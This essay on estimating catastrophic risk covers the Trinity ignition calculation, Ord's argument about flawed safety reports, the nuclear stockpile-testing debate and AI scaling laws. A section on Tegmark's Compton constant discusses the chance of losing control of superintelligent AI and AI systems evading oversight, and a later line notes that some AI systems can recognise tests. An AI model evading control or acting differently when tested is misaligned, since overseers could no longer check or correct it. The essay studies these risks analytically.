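Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. The table varies these assumptions.

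| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Full risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller achieves nothing, as the second row shows. Having another team look for mistakes helps far more, provided it can find most of them. Even good journals publish flawed work. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of the Large Hadron Collider, cites a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results. It concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance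 that its safety assessment is wrong.

The real risk may be far below this ceiling, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion and most published errors do not overturn the result. The last row of the table shows how much the overall risk depends on the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

That number also answers an objection that Ord and his co-authors discuss, which is that their reasoning might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. People have dropped pencils countless times, and a mistake in an argument that this is safe would give no reason to expect a disaster. A reader of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, raises a cleverer version of the objection. The reader argues that the atmosphere might equally have ignited because the physicists did *not* explode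 the bomb, and that one needs a reason to consider one possibility more likely than the other. The physicists had such a reason at Trinity, because exploding the bomb, unlike leaving it unexploded, would create temperatures that had never occurred on Earth, through a mechanism they could name.

Ord and his colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the example from the first row, the risk is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

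Applied to Trinity, the argument casts doubt on Compton's supposed threshold of three in a million. Ord thinks the physicists should have been sure that the chance of a major error was below 1 per cent. If it was exactly 1 per cent, the chance of ignition given such an error would have to be below three in 10,000 to keep the total risk under the threshold. The two parts of LA-602 help, because a mistake about the cross section would not have changed the huge shortfall in energy. It seems plausible to measure the safety of such an argument by how many separate mistakes it would take to defeat it.

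### Two calculations in one summer

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord uses the physicists' own record to argue that they could have been wrong. He observes that the Berkeley meeting of 1942 led to two major calculations about fusion. The one about the atmosphere was right, but he believes Castle Bravo showed that the one about lithium was wrong. He does not conclude that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was 50 per cent, only that people should not stake the future of humanity on such a record.

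The lithium half of this comparison is now doubtful. According to Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did*, Konopinski did suggest at Berkeley that reactions involving lithium might make tritium inside a bomb. But Bates and Chadwick have since found that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, so the test is weak evidence of a mistake about lithium at Berkeley twelve years earlier.

Another calculation from the same summer is a better example of Ord's point. The group concluded that an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, and Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought it might be very easy. It turned out to be very difficult. Teller spent years on a hydrogen bomb of this kind. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) reports that calculations kept showing the design would fail because energy losses exceeded the gains. The design that worked used compression and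 grew out of an idea Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951.

The physicists had therefore compared energy gains with energy losses for two materials in the summer of 1942, and got one comparison wrong because they thought fusion was easier than it is. The same mistake about nitrogen would have been a safe one, since it would have led them to exaggerate the danger of igniting the air. But they did not know at the time that their error was in that direction.

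Ord also objects that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and that the scientists had a motive to believe the bomb was safe because they wanted it to go ahead. He suggests that the project could have asked a "red team" to make the best possible case for stopping, and a second group of physicists to work on the problem separately. Either would have taken little effort. He also doubts that a few scientists from one country were entitled to decide the matter for everyone else.

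### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to follow Compton's example. He and three of his students proposed the Compton constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study of how reliably weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones. In May 2025 he told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence must calculate the probability of losing control of it, and that "we feel good about it" is not enough. He said that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the political will for international safety rules.

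Tegmark puts his own estimate at over 90 per cent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda he helped write, more modestly recommends combining several methods of control and trying to work out how likely they are to succeed together.

The study points out that a single risk estimate may not be enough. If developers depend on oversight at regular intervals, and each failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks every time. With a 1 per cent risk each month, that chance would be 0.99¹²⁰ after ten years, or about 30 per cent. The risk of igniting the atmosphere did not build up in this way, because the Trinity test showed that a bomb of that size does not ignite the air, and exploding another of the same size did not add to the risk. A new AI system, however, may differ from the last one in ways that affect whether developers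 can control it.

Singham's readers were unimpressed by the proposal. One offered to bet that the 90 per cent came from made-up numbers in a made-up equation. Another said that the bomb's makers at least knew enough physics to do a calculation, and asked what an AI calculation would measure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who often criticise inflated claims about AI, made a more careful case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a probability can come from counting past cases, as insurers do with accidents, from a well-tested theory, or from subjective judgement. Because there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity and no well-tested theory of AI, only subjective judgement is left, and they argue that such forecasts are feelings presented as numbers. Nor can anyone check whether a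 forecaster is good at estimating rare catastrophes, because there are too few results to score.

On this account LA-602 counts as a deduction, because it rested on laws that physicists had tested elsewhere and didn't require an earlier case of a planet burning. The Compton constant is mostly judgement for now, despite its name. Tegmark's study does contain measurements, but they come from existing models overseeing one another in artificial tasks, and the step from there to superintelligence is much longer than the step from known nuclear physics to nitrogen. There is also no equivalent of the 2-barn ceiling for AI. Nobody knows a limit on how good an AI system could become at evading control, so nobody can be sure that an assumption about it is pessimistic.

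The philosopher Huw Price defends the use of rough probabilities in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching it. Like people assessing the risks of AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that the probabilities needed to manage risks are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice.

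Price is right that a decision cannot wait for a perfect number. But that justifies using an estimate that is presented as a judgement, and Tegmark asks for a calculation. A figure of 90 per cent in a company's report would look as authoritative as a reactor's k, with far less evidence behind it. A company with a product to sell could just as easily arrive at 1 per cent. The number would also change with how people responded to it, whereas the behaviour of nitrogen does not depend on what anyone publishes about it.

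However, doubt about the method weakens a high estimate less than one might expect. Suppose that Tegmark's argument has an even chance of being worthless, and that without it the risk would be 5 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 90 plus 0.5 × 5, or about 48 per cent. The possibility of error cuts this estimate only by about half, whereas it can make a tiny one a thousand times larger. Dismissing the danger would require positive grounds for a low number, which critics of the Compton constant have not supplied. A developer who claims that a system is almost certainly safe needs such grounds too, including when making the claim in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

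### The dispute of August 2026

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, brought up the story again in August 2026, in connection with a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". He said American laboratories could probably coordinate with each other, but he was more worried about an arms race with China. He recalled that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with the test anyway. He feared that competition between countries would again lead people to take terrible risks.

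A critic replied with a long essay on the physics. It said that the scientists did raise the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, but then investigated it and found the probability to be zero "with reasonable certainty". Teller, who had raised the possibility, put his name to the report that dismissed it. The scientists had also worried much more about nitrogen than oxygen.

The critic is right on the main point, that the physicists at Trinity did not think they were gambling with the atmosphere, so the episode fails as a story about reckless scientists. But the critic relies heavily on LA-602, which was written after the test, and treats the question as more settled than it is on the report's last page. The physicists also judged their own work, in secret and in the middle of a war.

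Zhao's fear about competition does not depend on his version of the story being true. In 1942 Compton believed that Germany might get the bomb first, but by his own account he was still prepared to give up the bomb if the physicists could not rule out a catastrophe. They ruled it out within months because the question was narrow and the physics was largely known. An AI company that paused to ask the same question today could not expect an answer so quickly, and its competitors would know that.

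## How weapons laboratories trust bombs they cannot explode

The United States exploded about a thousand nuclear devices between 1945 and 1992, and none since. The directors of its weapons laboratories still have to tell the president every year whether the warheads would work. They have more practice than anyone else at relying on calculations instead of full-scale tests, but their predecessors learned to make those calculations when they could still check the results against explosions. For years the laboratories also insisted that they needed the tests.

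### Two reports from one laboratory

Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore in California, designed the country's nuclear weapons. In 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore whether ageing warheads would stay reliable if a treaty banned nuclear tests. They wanted the answer to come from Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and the only one there who publicly disagreed with its management. The laboratory's director agreed to the request, but he also had George Miller, who ran the weapons work, write a separate report. The two reports, both dated October 1987, reached opposite conclusions.

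In *Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (1987), Miller, Brown and Alonso argued that the stockpile needed continued testing. They listed 15 designs, about a third of those deployed since 1958, that had required nuclear tests after deployment to find or fix a problem. They wrote that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases.

Most modern warheads have two stages. A fission explosion in the first stage, called the primary, ignites fusion in the second. The primary also contains some fusion fuel, which releases extra neutrons that increase the primary's yield. Designers call this effect boosting. If the boosting is too weak, the second stage may not ignite.

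- The W80 was a warhead for cruise missiles. Its designers had tested it extensively without nuclear explosions, even in the cold, and found nothing wrong. In a nuclear test at the lowest temperature it had to withstand, the primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield. A modified design worked, but in 1987 the designers still could not reproduce the failure from basic physics.
- The explosive in the W68, a submarine missile warhead, was decomposing, so the laboratory rebuilt the warheads with a more stable one that it had tested years before. The yield was lower than expected. Other materials had changed too, partly because suppliers had gone out of business, and nobody could tell which change was responsible.
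- The W45 went into service just after a pause in testing between 1958 and 1961. Its designers could easily calculate how fast one of its parts would decay radioactively, but they misjudged what the decay would do. An aged version gave half the expected yield.
- The same pause kept designers from testing a safer primary for the W47, so they fitted a mechanical safety device instead. Corrosion later jammed it in so many warheads that a large share would have been duds.

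In each case, Miller and his colleagues stressed, experts had thought the weapon reliable when it entered service.

Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, reviewed 14 designs that opponents of a test ban often cited. He concluded that the problems with those designs had "little if any relevance" to the warheads in service in 1987. He thought the existing designs were robust enough that the laboratories could rebuild old warheads without exploding any of the rebuilt ones.

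The arms-control scholar Steve Fetter later defended a similar view in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (1992). He wrote that two-thirds of the problems were design errors, and that the laboratories had found and fixed all of them within four years of first production. Most of them were in warheads designed in the late 1950s. If a current warhead wore out, he argued, the military could remake it to the original specification or put a different one on the missile.

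The two sides also disagreed about how often nuclear tests had revealed problems in stockpiled weapons. Miller and his colleagues credited testing with revealing the problem in about eleven of their fifteen designs, whereas Fetter wrote that this had happened only once. Much of the gap comes from what they counted. The relevant column of the Livermore table covers problems that tests "identified or evaluated", so it includes problems that somebody already suspected. The fifteen also include the W80, whose fault appeared just before deployment, and nine designs whose problems at least partly concerned safety. But Fetter's figure looks too low, because the case histories describe four deployed warheads (the W84, W47, W45 and B61) in which a nuclear test first revealed a fault.

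The Livermore leaders' best evidence is the surprising yields of the W68 and W84. Both weapons were recent, and the experienced designers who had predicted their yields could not explain afterwards what had gone wrong. The W68 also weakens the case for Kidder's remedy, because it shows how hard it is to build the same weapon twice. However, the rebuilt W68 still had an acceptable yield, even though the designers had predicted it wrongly.

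### Why first tests usually succeeded

Supporters of a ban also pointed out that designers had an excellent record of predicting the yield of a new device in its first nuclear test. Miller and colleagues agreed but thought the record misleading. They argued that the predictions were accurate because the people making them had years of test experience or worked under someone who did, and because most new devices varied a familiar design, with generous margins that the designers called "fat". The surprises came later, when designers trimmed the margins to make a warhead lighter or tested it at extreme temperatures.

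The weapons designers who knew most about first-time success attributed it to experience and wide margins, and they called their field "largely an empirical science". This is relevant to the claim that the bomb worked first time, because the Los Alamos team in 1945 lacked that experience, though it had some of the margin.

Miller's own career includes a failure of the kind one would expect without those advantages. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) recalls joining a group in 1974 that was designing the second stage of the B77 bomb. The design involved ideas for which nobody yet had the right computational tools, and it did not perform as expected. He took over the group, which produced a completely new design in about four months and tested it successfully at nearly full yield.

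### The meeting of May 1993

The laboratories won the argument in the late 1980s, but then the Cold War ended. In 1992 Congress attached a moratorium on testing to a bill that funded a particle accelerator in Texas. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly because he believed he needed the accelerator to win the state. The law allowed up to 15 more tests to prepare the stockpile for a permanent ban.

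Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, feared that those 15 tests would lead to many more. On 17 and 18 May 1993 she had the laboratory directors come to Washington to explain why they needed the tests. They brought a full-size model of a nuclear weapon, sliced in half, to teach her how one worked. To their dismay, she had also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban, Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, to argue with them while she watched. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who interviewed ten of the people present, describes the meeting in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

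The ten accounts differ, but in all of them the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests if they received as much money as they had for testing. This proposal led to the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which had an initial budget of $4.5 billion a year.

The laboratories' technical opinion may have followed their funding. They said testing was indispensable while it was their main business, and said they could do without it once the government offered to pay for other work. Gusterson is struck that Livermore reversed its position within a decade and built an internal consensus around the new one. But an opinion that suits the laboratories' funding can still be correct, and they did acquire much better tools after 1993.

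### What replaced the tests

Stewardship has three main parts. The laboratories simulate warheads on supercomputers, do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and compare each weapon's margin for error with the uncertainty in their knowledge of it.

The simulations depend on old tests. Designers used to adjust a program until it reproduced a particular explosion, sometimes with different adjustments for weapons in the same family. Miller writes that today's programs, running on computers ten million times as powerful as those of the early 1990s, can match test results for whole categories of warhead, often without much adjustment. This is an improvement, because a program with few adjustable numbers is less likely to match past results by accident. But no single approach yet reproduces every American test.

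The experiments provide numbers that designers once had to guess. Scientists X-ray imploding metal, measure how explosives and plutonium have changed with age, and use the lasers at Livermore's National Ignition Facility to heat materials to the temperatures of a nuclear explosion. According to a summary by the American Physical Society, a National Academy of Sciences panel expected most ageing problems to affect non-nuclear parts, which the laboratories can test fully under a ban on nuclear tests.

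The ignition facility has been a public test of such simulations. Its director predicted that by late 2012 it would ignite a capsule of fusion fuel and get more energy out than the lasers put in. The capsules released less energy than the programs had predicted, and ignition took until December 2022. Critics can reasonably cite the ten-year delay as evidence that the programs were unreliable outside familiar conditions. Miller instead concludes that the laboratories can solve a very hard problem by combining simulation with experiment. Both conclusions can be true, but the scientists reached ignition by trying repeatedly, which nobody can do with a deployed warhead under a test ban.

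In September 2025 the defence analyst Mark Schneider argued that the United States should resume nuclear tests. He compared the existing policy to putting aircraft into service without flying them. At the end of October President Trump announced that the country would test "on an equal basis" with others. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions.

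Miller, by then a retired director of Livermore, published his reply to Schneider in November. He had told Congress in 1992 that further limits on testing would be imprudent, but he now thought the stockpile did not need explosive tests. In 1987 he and his co-authors had called testing the most important step in certifying a weapon, but in 2025 he wrote that nuclear weapons "were never certified by nuclear tests" and that testing had often not been the most important part of the process.

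His later account is easier to defend with arithmetic. The laboratories usually exploded fewer than ten examples of each design. Even ten successes out of ten would give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below 26 per cent, which is far too high a limit for a weapon meant to be highly reliable. Designers must always have relied mainly on something other than the count of successful tests, which both reports call judgement. The underlying dispute was about whether designers could maintain that judgement without tests.

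### Margin and uncertainty

Weapons designers try to quantify that judgement with the ratio of margin to uncertainty. The margin, M, is the gap between a part's expected performance and the level at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the designers think they might be. If M/U is above 1, the weapon should work even if all the errors they have allowed for reduce the margin.

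According to the American Physical Society's summary, the most likely nuclear effect of ageing is a primary too weak to ignite the second stage. In an invented example, a warhead's primary should yield 10 kilotons and its second stage needs at least 7, so the margin is 3 kilotons. If the yield could be off by 1 kiloton and the requirement by 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1.5 kilotons and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. The table tracks this warhead as it ages and shows two possible remedies.

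| Condition | Expected yield (kt) | Margin, M | Uncertainty, U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 3 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Aged | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 1.25 |
| Aged, after experiments on old plutonium | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Aged, after changes that strengthen the primary | 11 | 4 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 2.0 |

Scientists can therefore restore the ratio by learning more or by adding margin. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that an earlier panel recommended larger margins for primaries and strict limits on changes to tested designs.

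Nobody at Los Alamos used this ratio in 1945, but it can be calculated from the figures for Trinity, the test of the plutonium bomb. The laboratory expected 4,000 tons and needed 1,000 for a usable weapon, so the margin was 3,000. It planned its experiments for yields as low as 100 tons. If that counts as the pessimistic limit, the uncertainty was 3,900 and the ratio 0.77. For the uranium bomb, scientists expected about 15,000 tons and at least 5,000, so the margin was 14,000, the uncertainty 10,000 and the ratio 1.4. These numbers are rough, but they are consistent with the project's decisions to test the plutonium bomb and drop the uranium bomb untested.

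The obvious weakness of the ratio is that U includes only the errors that somebody has thought of. Before the cold test of the W80, the designers could have calculated a high ratio from their simulations and non-nuclear experiments, and it would have been worthless. The ratio also depends on how designers combine the errors. The table adds them, which assumes that they all go in the wrong direction at once. If the errors are independent, designers might instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which would raise the new warhead's ratio from 2.0 to about 2.7 without any change in the weapon.

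### How designers learned their judgement

Gusterson arrived in Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student in anthropology to study weapons scientists. He found that tests, besides checking the weapons, trained young designers and determined who had authority in the laboratory, because they tested people as well as bombs. In his view, stewardship has given the laboratories new ways to train designers and rank their judgement.

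He was not sure that the new methods were as good. In 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that his judgement is excellent. Fetter had raised the same worry three years earlier, though he supported a test ban. He suggested that scientists may become *more* confident in their theories without experiments to prove them wrong, especially if the colleagues who care most about experimental proof leave. He also pointed out that a weapon's reliability could fall while people's confidence in it stayed high, or the reverse.

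In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn by practice and never fully write down. If one generation of designers retired without training another, that knowledge would be lost. Drawings and equations would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would partly have to invent it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that even a test ban could cause some of this loss.

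In a 1987 Livermore report, Miller and colleagues wrote that no specification had ever been complete and that workers in the production plants learned to fill the gaps. They also thought that designers' judgement could deteriorate in as little as three to five years, and believed this had begun to happen during the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961. If Miller's later assessment is right, that forecast now looks too pessimistic about maintaining old weapons. But he also concedes that the skills needed for major design changes have atrophied.

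A serious objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that countries new to nuclear weapons seem to manage without apprenticeship. Fetter wrote in 1992 that a capable country could design a simple bomb and have high confidence in it without a nuclear test, and that only a lack of uranium or plutonium held many such countries back. Sweden reportedly produced such a design in the 1950s. The Manhattan Project is an even clearer case, because its physicists had nobody to learn from, though they spent two years at Los Alamos acquiring practical skill. Tacit knowledge probably matters less for a crude bomb with wide margins than for a compact modern warhead.

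Gusterson's account is open to a different objection, which is that explaining how a group of scientists came to agree does not show that they are wrong. The same social process could produce justified confidence or an illusion, and Gusterson leaves open which it produced here. He recalls colleagues suggesting that what really matters is whether people believe the weapon works. That belief may be enough to deter an enemy, but it does not show whether the prediction is true.

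Kidder became a critic of stewardship. In a 1997 article in *Nature*, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he wrote that the plans had serious flaws and that it would be better to remake proven weapons. Russia did this, but under stewardship the warheads change a little with each refurbishment. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* describes a worry that accumulated changes make the link to the tested designs "increasingly tenuous". Some people who share this worry conclude that only new tests could maintain confidence. Kidder shared it too, but he wanted fewer changes rather than new tests.

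### When a test resembles the real thing

A successful test is evidence of how a weapon will perform in use only if people judge the test to be similar enough to that use. MacKenzie made this point about the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The United States tested its missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, but in a war it would have fired them over the Arctic. Critics doubted that missiles that were accurate on the test route would be as accurate on the wartime one. Only test flights along the wartime route could have settled the matter, and even those would not have reproduced the conditions of a war.

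Nuclear tests raised the same difficulty. According to Miller, the laboratories almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way it would be used, so they had to rely on technical judgement to account for the difference. For the test that revealed the W84's low yield, the laboratory took a warhead that had been deployed for a year and altered it slightly to imitate certain effects of ageing. Anyone who thought those alterations unrealistic could have dismissed the result.

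Applying the Trinity result to the Nagasaki bomb also required a judgement of this kind. The Trinity device stood on a steel tower, but the bomb had to survive a flight and a fall and then detonate at the right height. The physicists had good reasons to think that these differences would not change the nuclear explosion.

Test results and theory constrain the judgements of similarity that MacKenzie describes. The W80 surprised everyone involved, which could not have happened if similarity were only a matter of opinion. Good theory also limits how much people can reasonably disagree, as it did when engineers fired ordinary uranium in place of uranium-235. Judgements of similarity are much less secure if the system being tested may recognise the test, as some AI systems can.

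### What the designers of 1945 did not yet know

By 1992 American designers could predict how a bomb would behave much better than their predecessors at Trinity could, partly because they had learned from exploding bombs. They used the tests to correct their programs, train their successors and find out where designs failed. Miller writes that a new concept needed fewer tests as the science improved, provided that it stayed reasonably close to what the laboratories had already tried. Before Trinity, the physicists had measured many of the parts but had never seen a complete bomb explode, so it would be a mistake to credit them with the later designers' competence.

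The laboratories needed decades of trials to make compact warheads dependable, and they could survive every failed trial. The two bombs of 1945 worked without that experience, so they must have needed less mastery than their modern successors. Their success therefore gives little reassurance to anyone hoping to repeat it with something more complicated.

AI developers can run a complete system far more often than anyone could explode a bomb, so they have many chances to build judgement through experience. But Miller trusts such experience only when new designs are well grounded in past tests and have enough margin. A more capable AI system may fail to meet that condition in exactly the respects that matter for safety. Miller also considers overconfidence the main risk for today's weapons laboratories, and doubts that a few demonstration explosions would cure it. He writes that the explosions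 would probably succeed, and so might make the designers more overconfident.

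## Predicting AI performance from the scale of training

AI developers can predict a system's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, far more accurately than Los Alamos predicted the yield of the Trinity device. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is the best evidence that AI development is predictable, and anyone who compares AI developers to alchemists has to account for it. It is harder to determine how much the loss reveals about what a system can do.

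### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Developers forecast AI performance with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results from models of very different sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They were trained on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given enough data, each doubling of the parameters reduced the loss by about 5 per cent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

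Loss also fell smoothly but slowly as computation increased. Each doubling of computation reduced the loss by about 3.4%, so halving it would take about 20 doublings, or a million times as much computation.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found instead that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They estimated that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, was four times too large for the amount of computation used to train it.

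They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same computation as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This was a proper prediction, because one of the methods behind it relied only on training runs that each used at most about a 190th of Gopher's computation.

The episode also shows how a smooth curve can mislead. The 2020 trends held over as many as seven orders of magnitude, yet developers who relied on them built oversized models for two years. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the weights during training. Earlier researchers had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. The curve accurately described experiments that were not a good guide to how best to train a large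 model.

### The formula in numbers

The 2022 law has three terms:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict perfectly which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

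Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰, and raising it to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D is 1.4 × 10¹², and raising it to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

The same constants give 1.99 for Gopher. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14.4 per cent, and a loss of 1.99 means about 13.6 per cent. The difference is small, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

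The constants were faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published graph. They found that the published formula fitted the data badly because Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 and a poor setting had made their fitting program stop too early. Hoffmann's team had also claimed a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refitted formula gives a ratio consistent with 20.

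The table works out both sets of constants for Chinchilla and for an imaginary model with a hundred times its parameters and data.

| Model | Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla | Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 100 times larger | Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
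| 100 times larger | Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.85 |

The two versions of the scaling law give predictions for Chinchilla that differ by less than 0.04. For the larger model, which would need 10,000 times the computation, the predictions differ by almost 0.10, and the two versions give different estimates of how much improvement is left. A scaling law is therefore most reliable for models close in scale to those used to fit it.

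Physicists in any laboratory can measure how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases and get the same answer. But Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of the constants in their scaling law depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, and so have no "fundamental meaning". A developer who changes that method has to fit the law again.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. It measured the loss on internal computer code that it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's result almost exactly matched the prediction. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or computation, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

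OpenAI also predicted a measure closer to a skill, GPT-4's pass rate on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, it found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell as a power of the computation. Suppose that a small model solves a typical problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, so that −ln(pass rate) is 2.3, and that the exponent is 0.2 (an invented figure). A thousand times the computation divides 2.3 by about four, which corresponds to a pass rate of 56 per cent. Even with a modest exponent, then, more computation can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a developer can predict this improvement from smaller models.

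OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method works only if the smaller models solve a problem occasionally, since nobody can fit a curve to a pass rate too low to measure. It therefore can't predict an ability that small models lack altogether, which is where a warning would be most valuable.

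Extrapolation failed on some tasks. In one, hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a gamble was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### Loss and yield

OpenAI's forecast of the loss was clearly more accurate than the official forecast for Trinity, which was too low by a factor of about six. But OpenAI had an easier task because it could measure many small versions of the model it was building, whereas Los Alamos could not explode a small version of its bomb. Fermi's extrapolation from small piles is closer to OpenAI's method, except that Fermi knew from theory that his curve led to a threshold.

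The two forecasts also use different kinds of scale. Loss is a logarithm, and errors look smaller on a logarithmic scale. The physicists' error at Trinity was only about 3 per cent when counted in doublings, but that would not have made their forecast a good one, because the destruction depends on the yield rather than its logarithm.

People want to know an AI model's capability in advance, much as they wanted to know the bomb's yield. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher suggests that two models can differ slightly in loss but greatly in capability. A developer who can forecast loss precisely may therefore still have only a vague forecast of what the model will be able to do.

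### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a model can learn a skill such as arithmetic while its loss barely changes. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and a model's probability of getting them right rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.00005.

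*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear abruptly. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion to show a similar jump in arithmetic, so the same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives a particularly steep example, in which accuracy on one benchmark rose from 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

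Experts have also misjudged why a model lacked an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture, so the main obstacle seems to have been scale.

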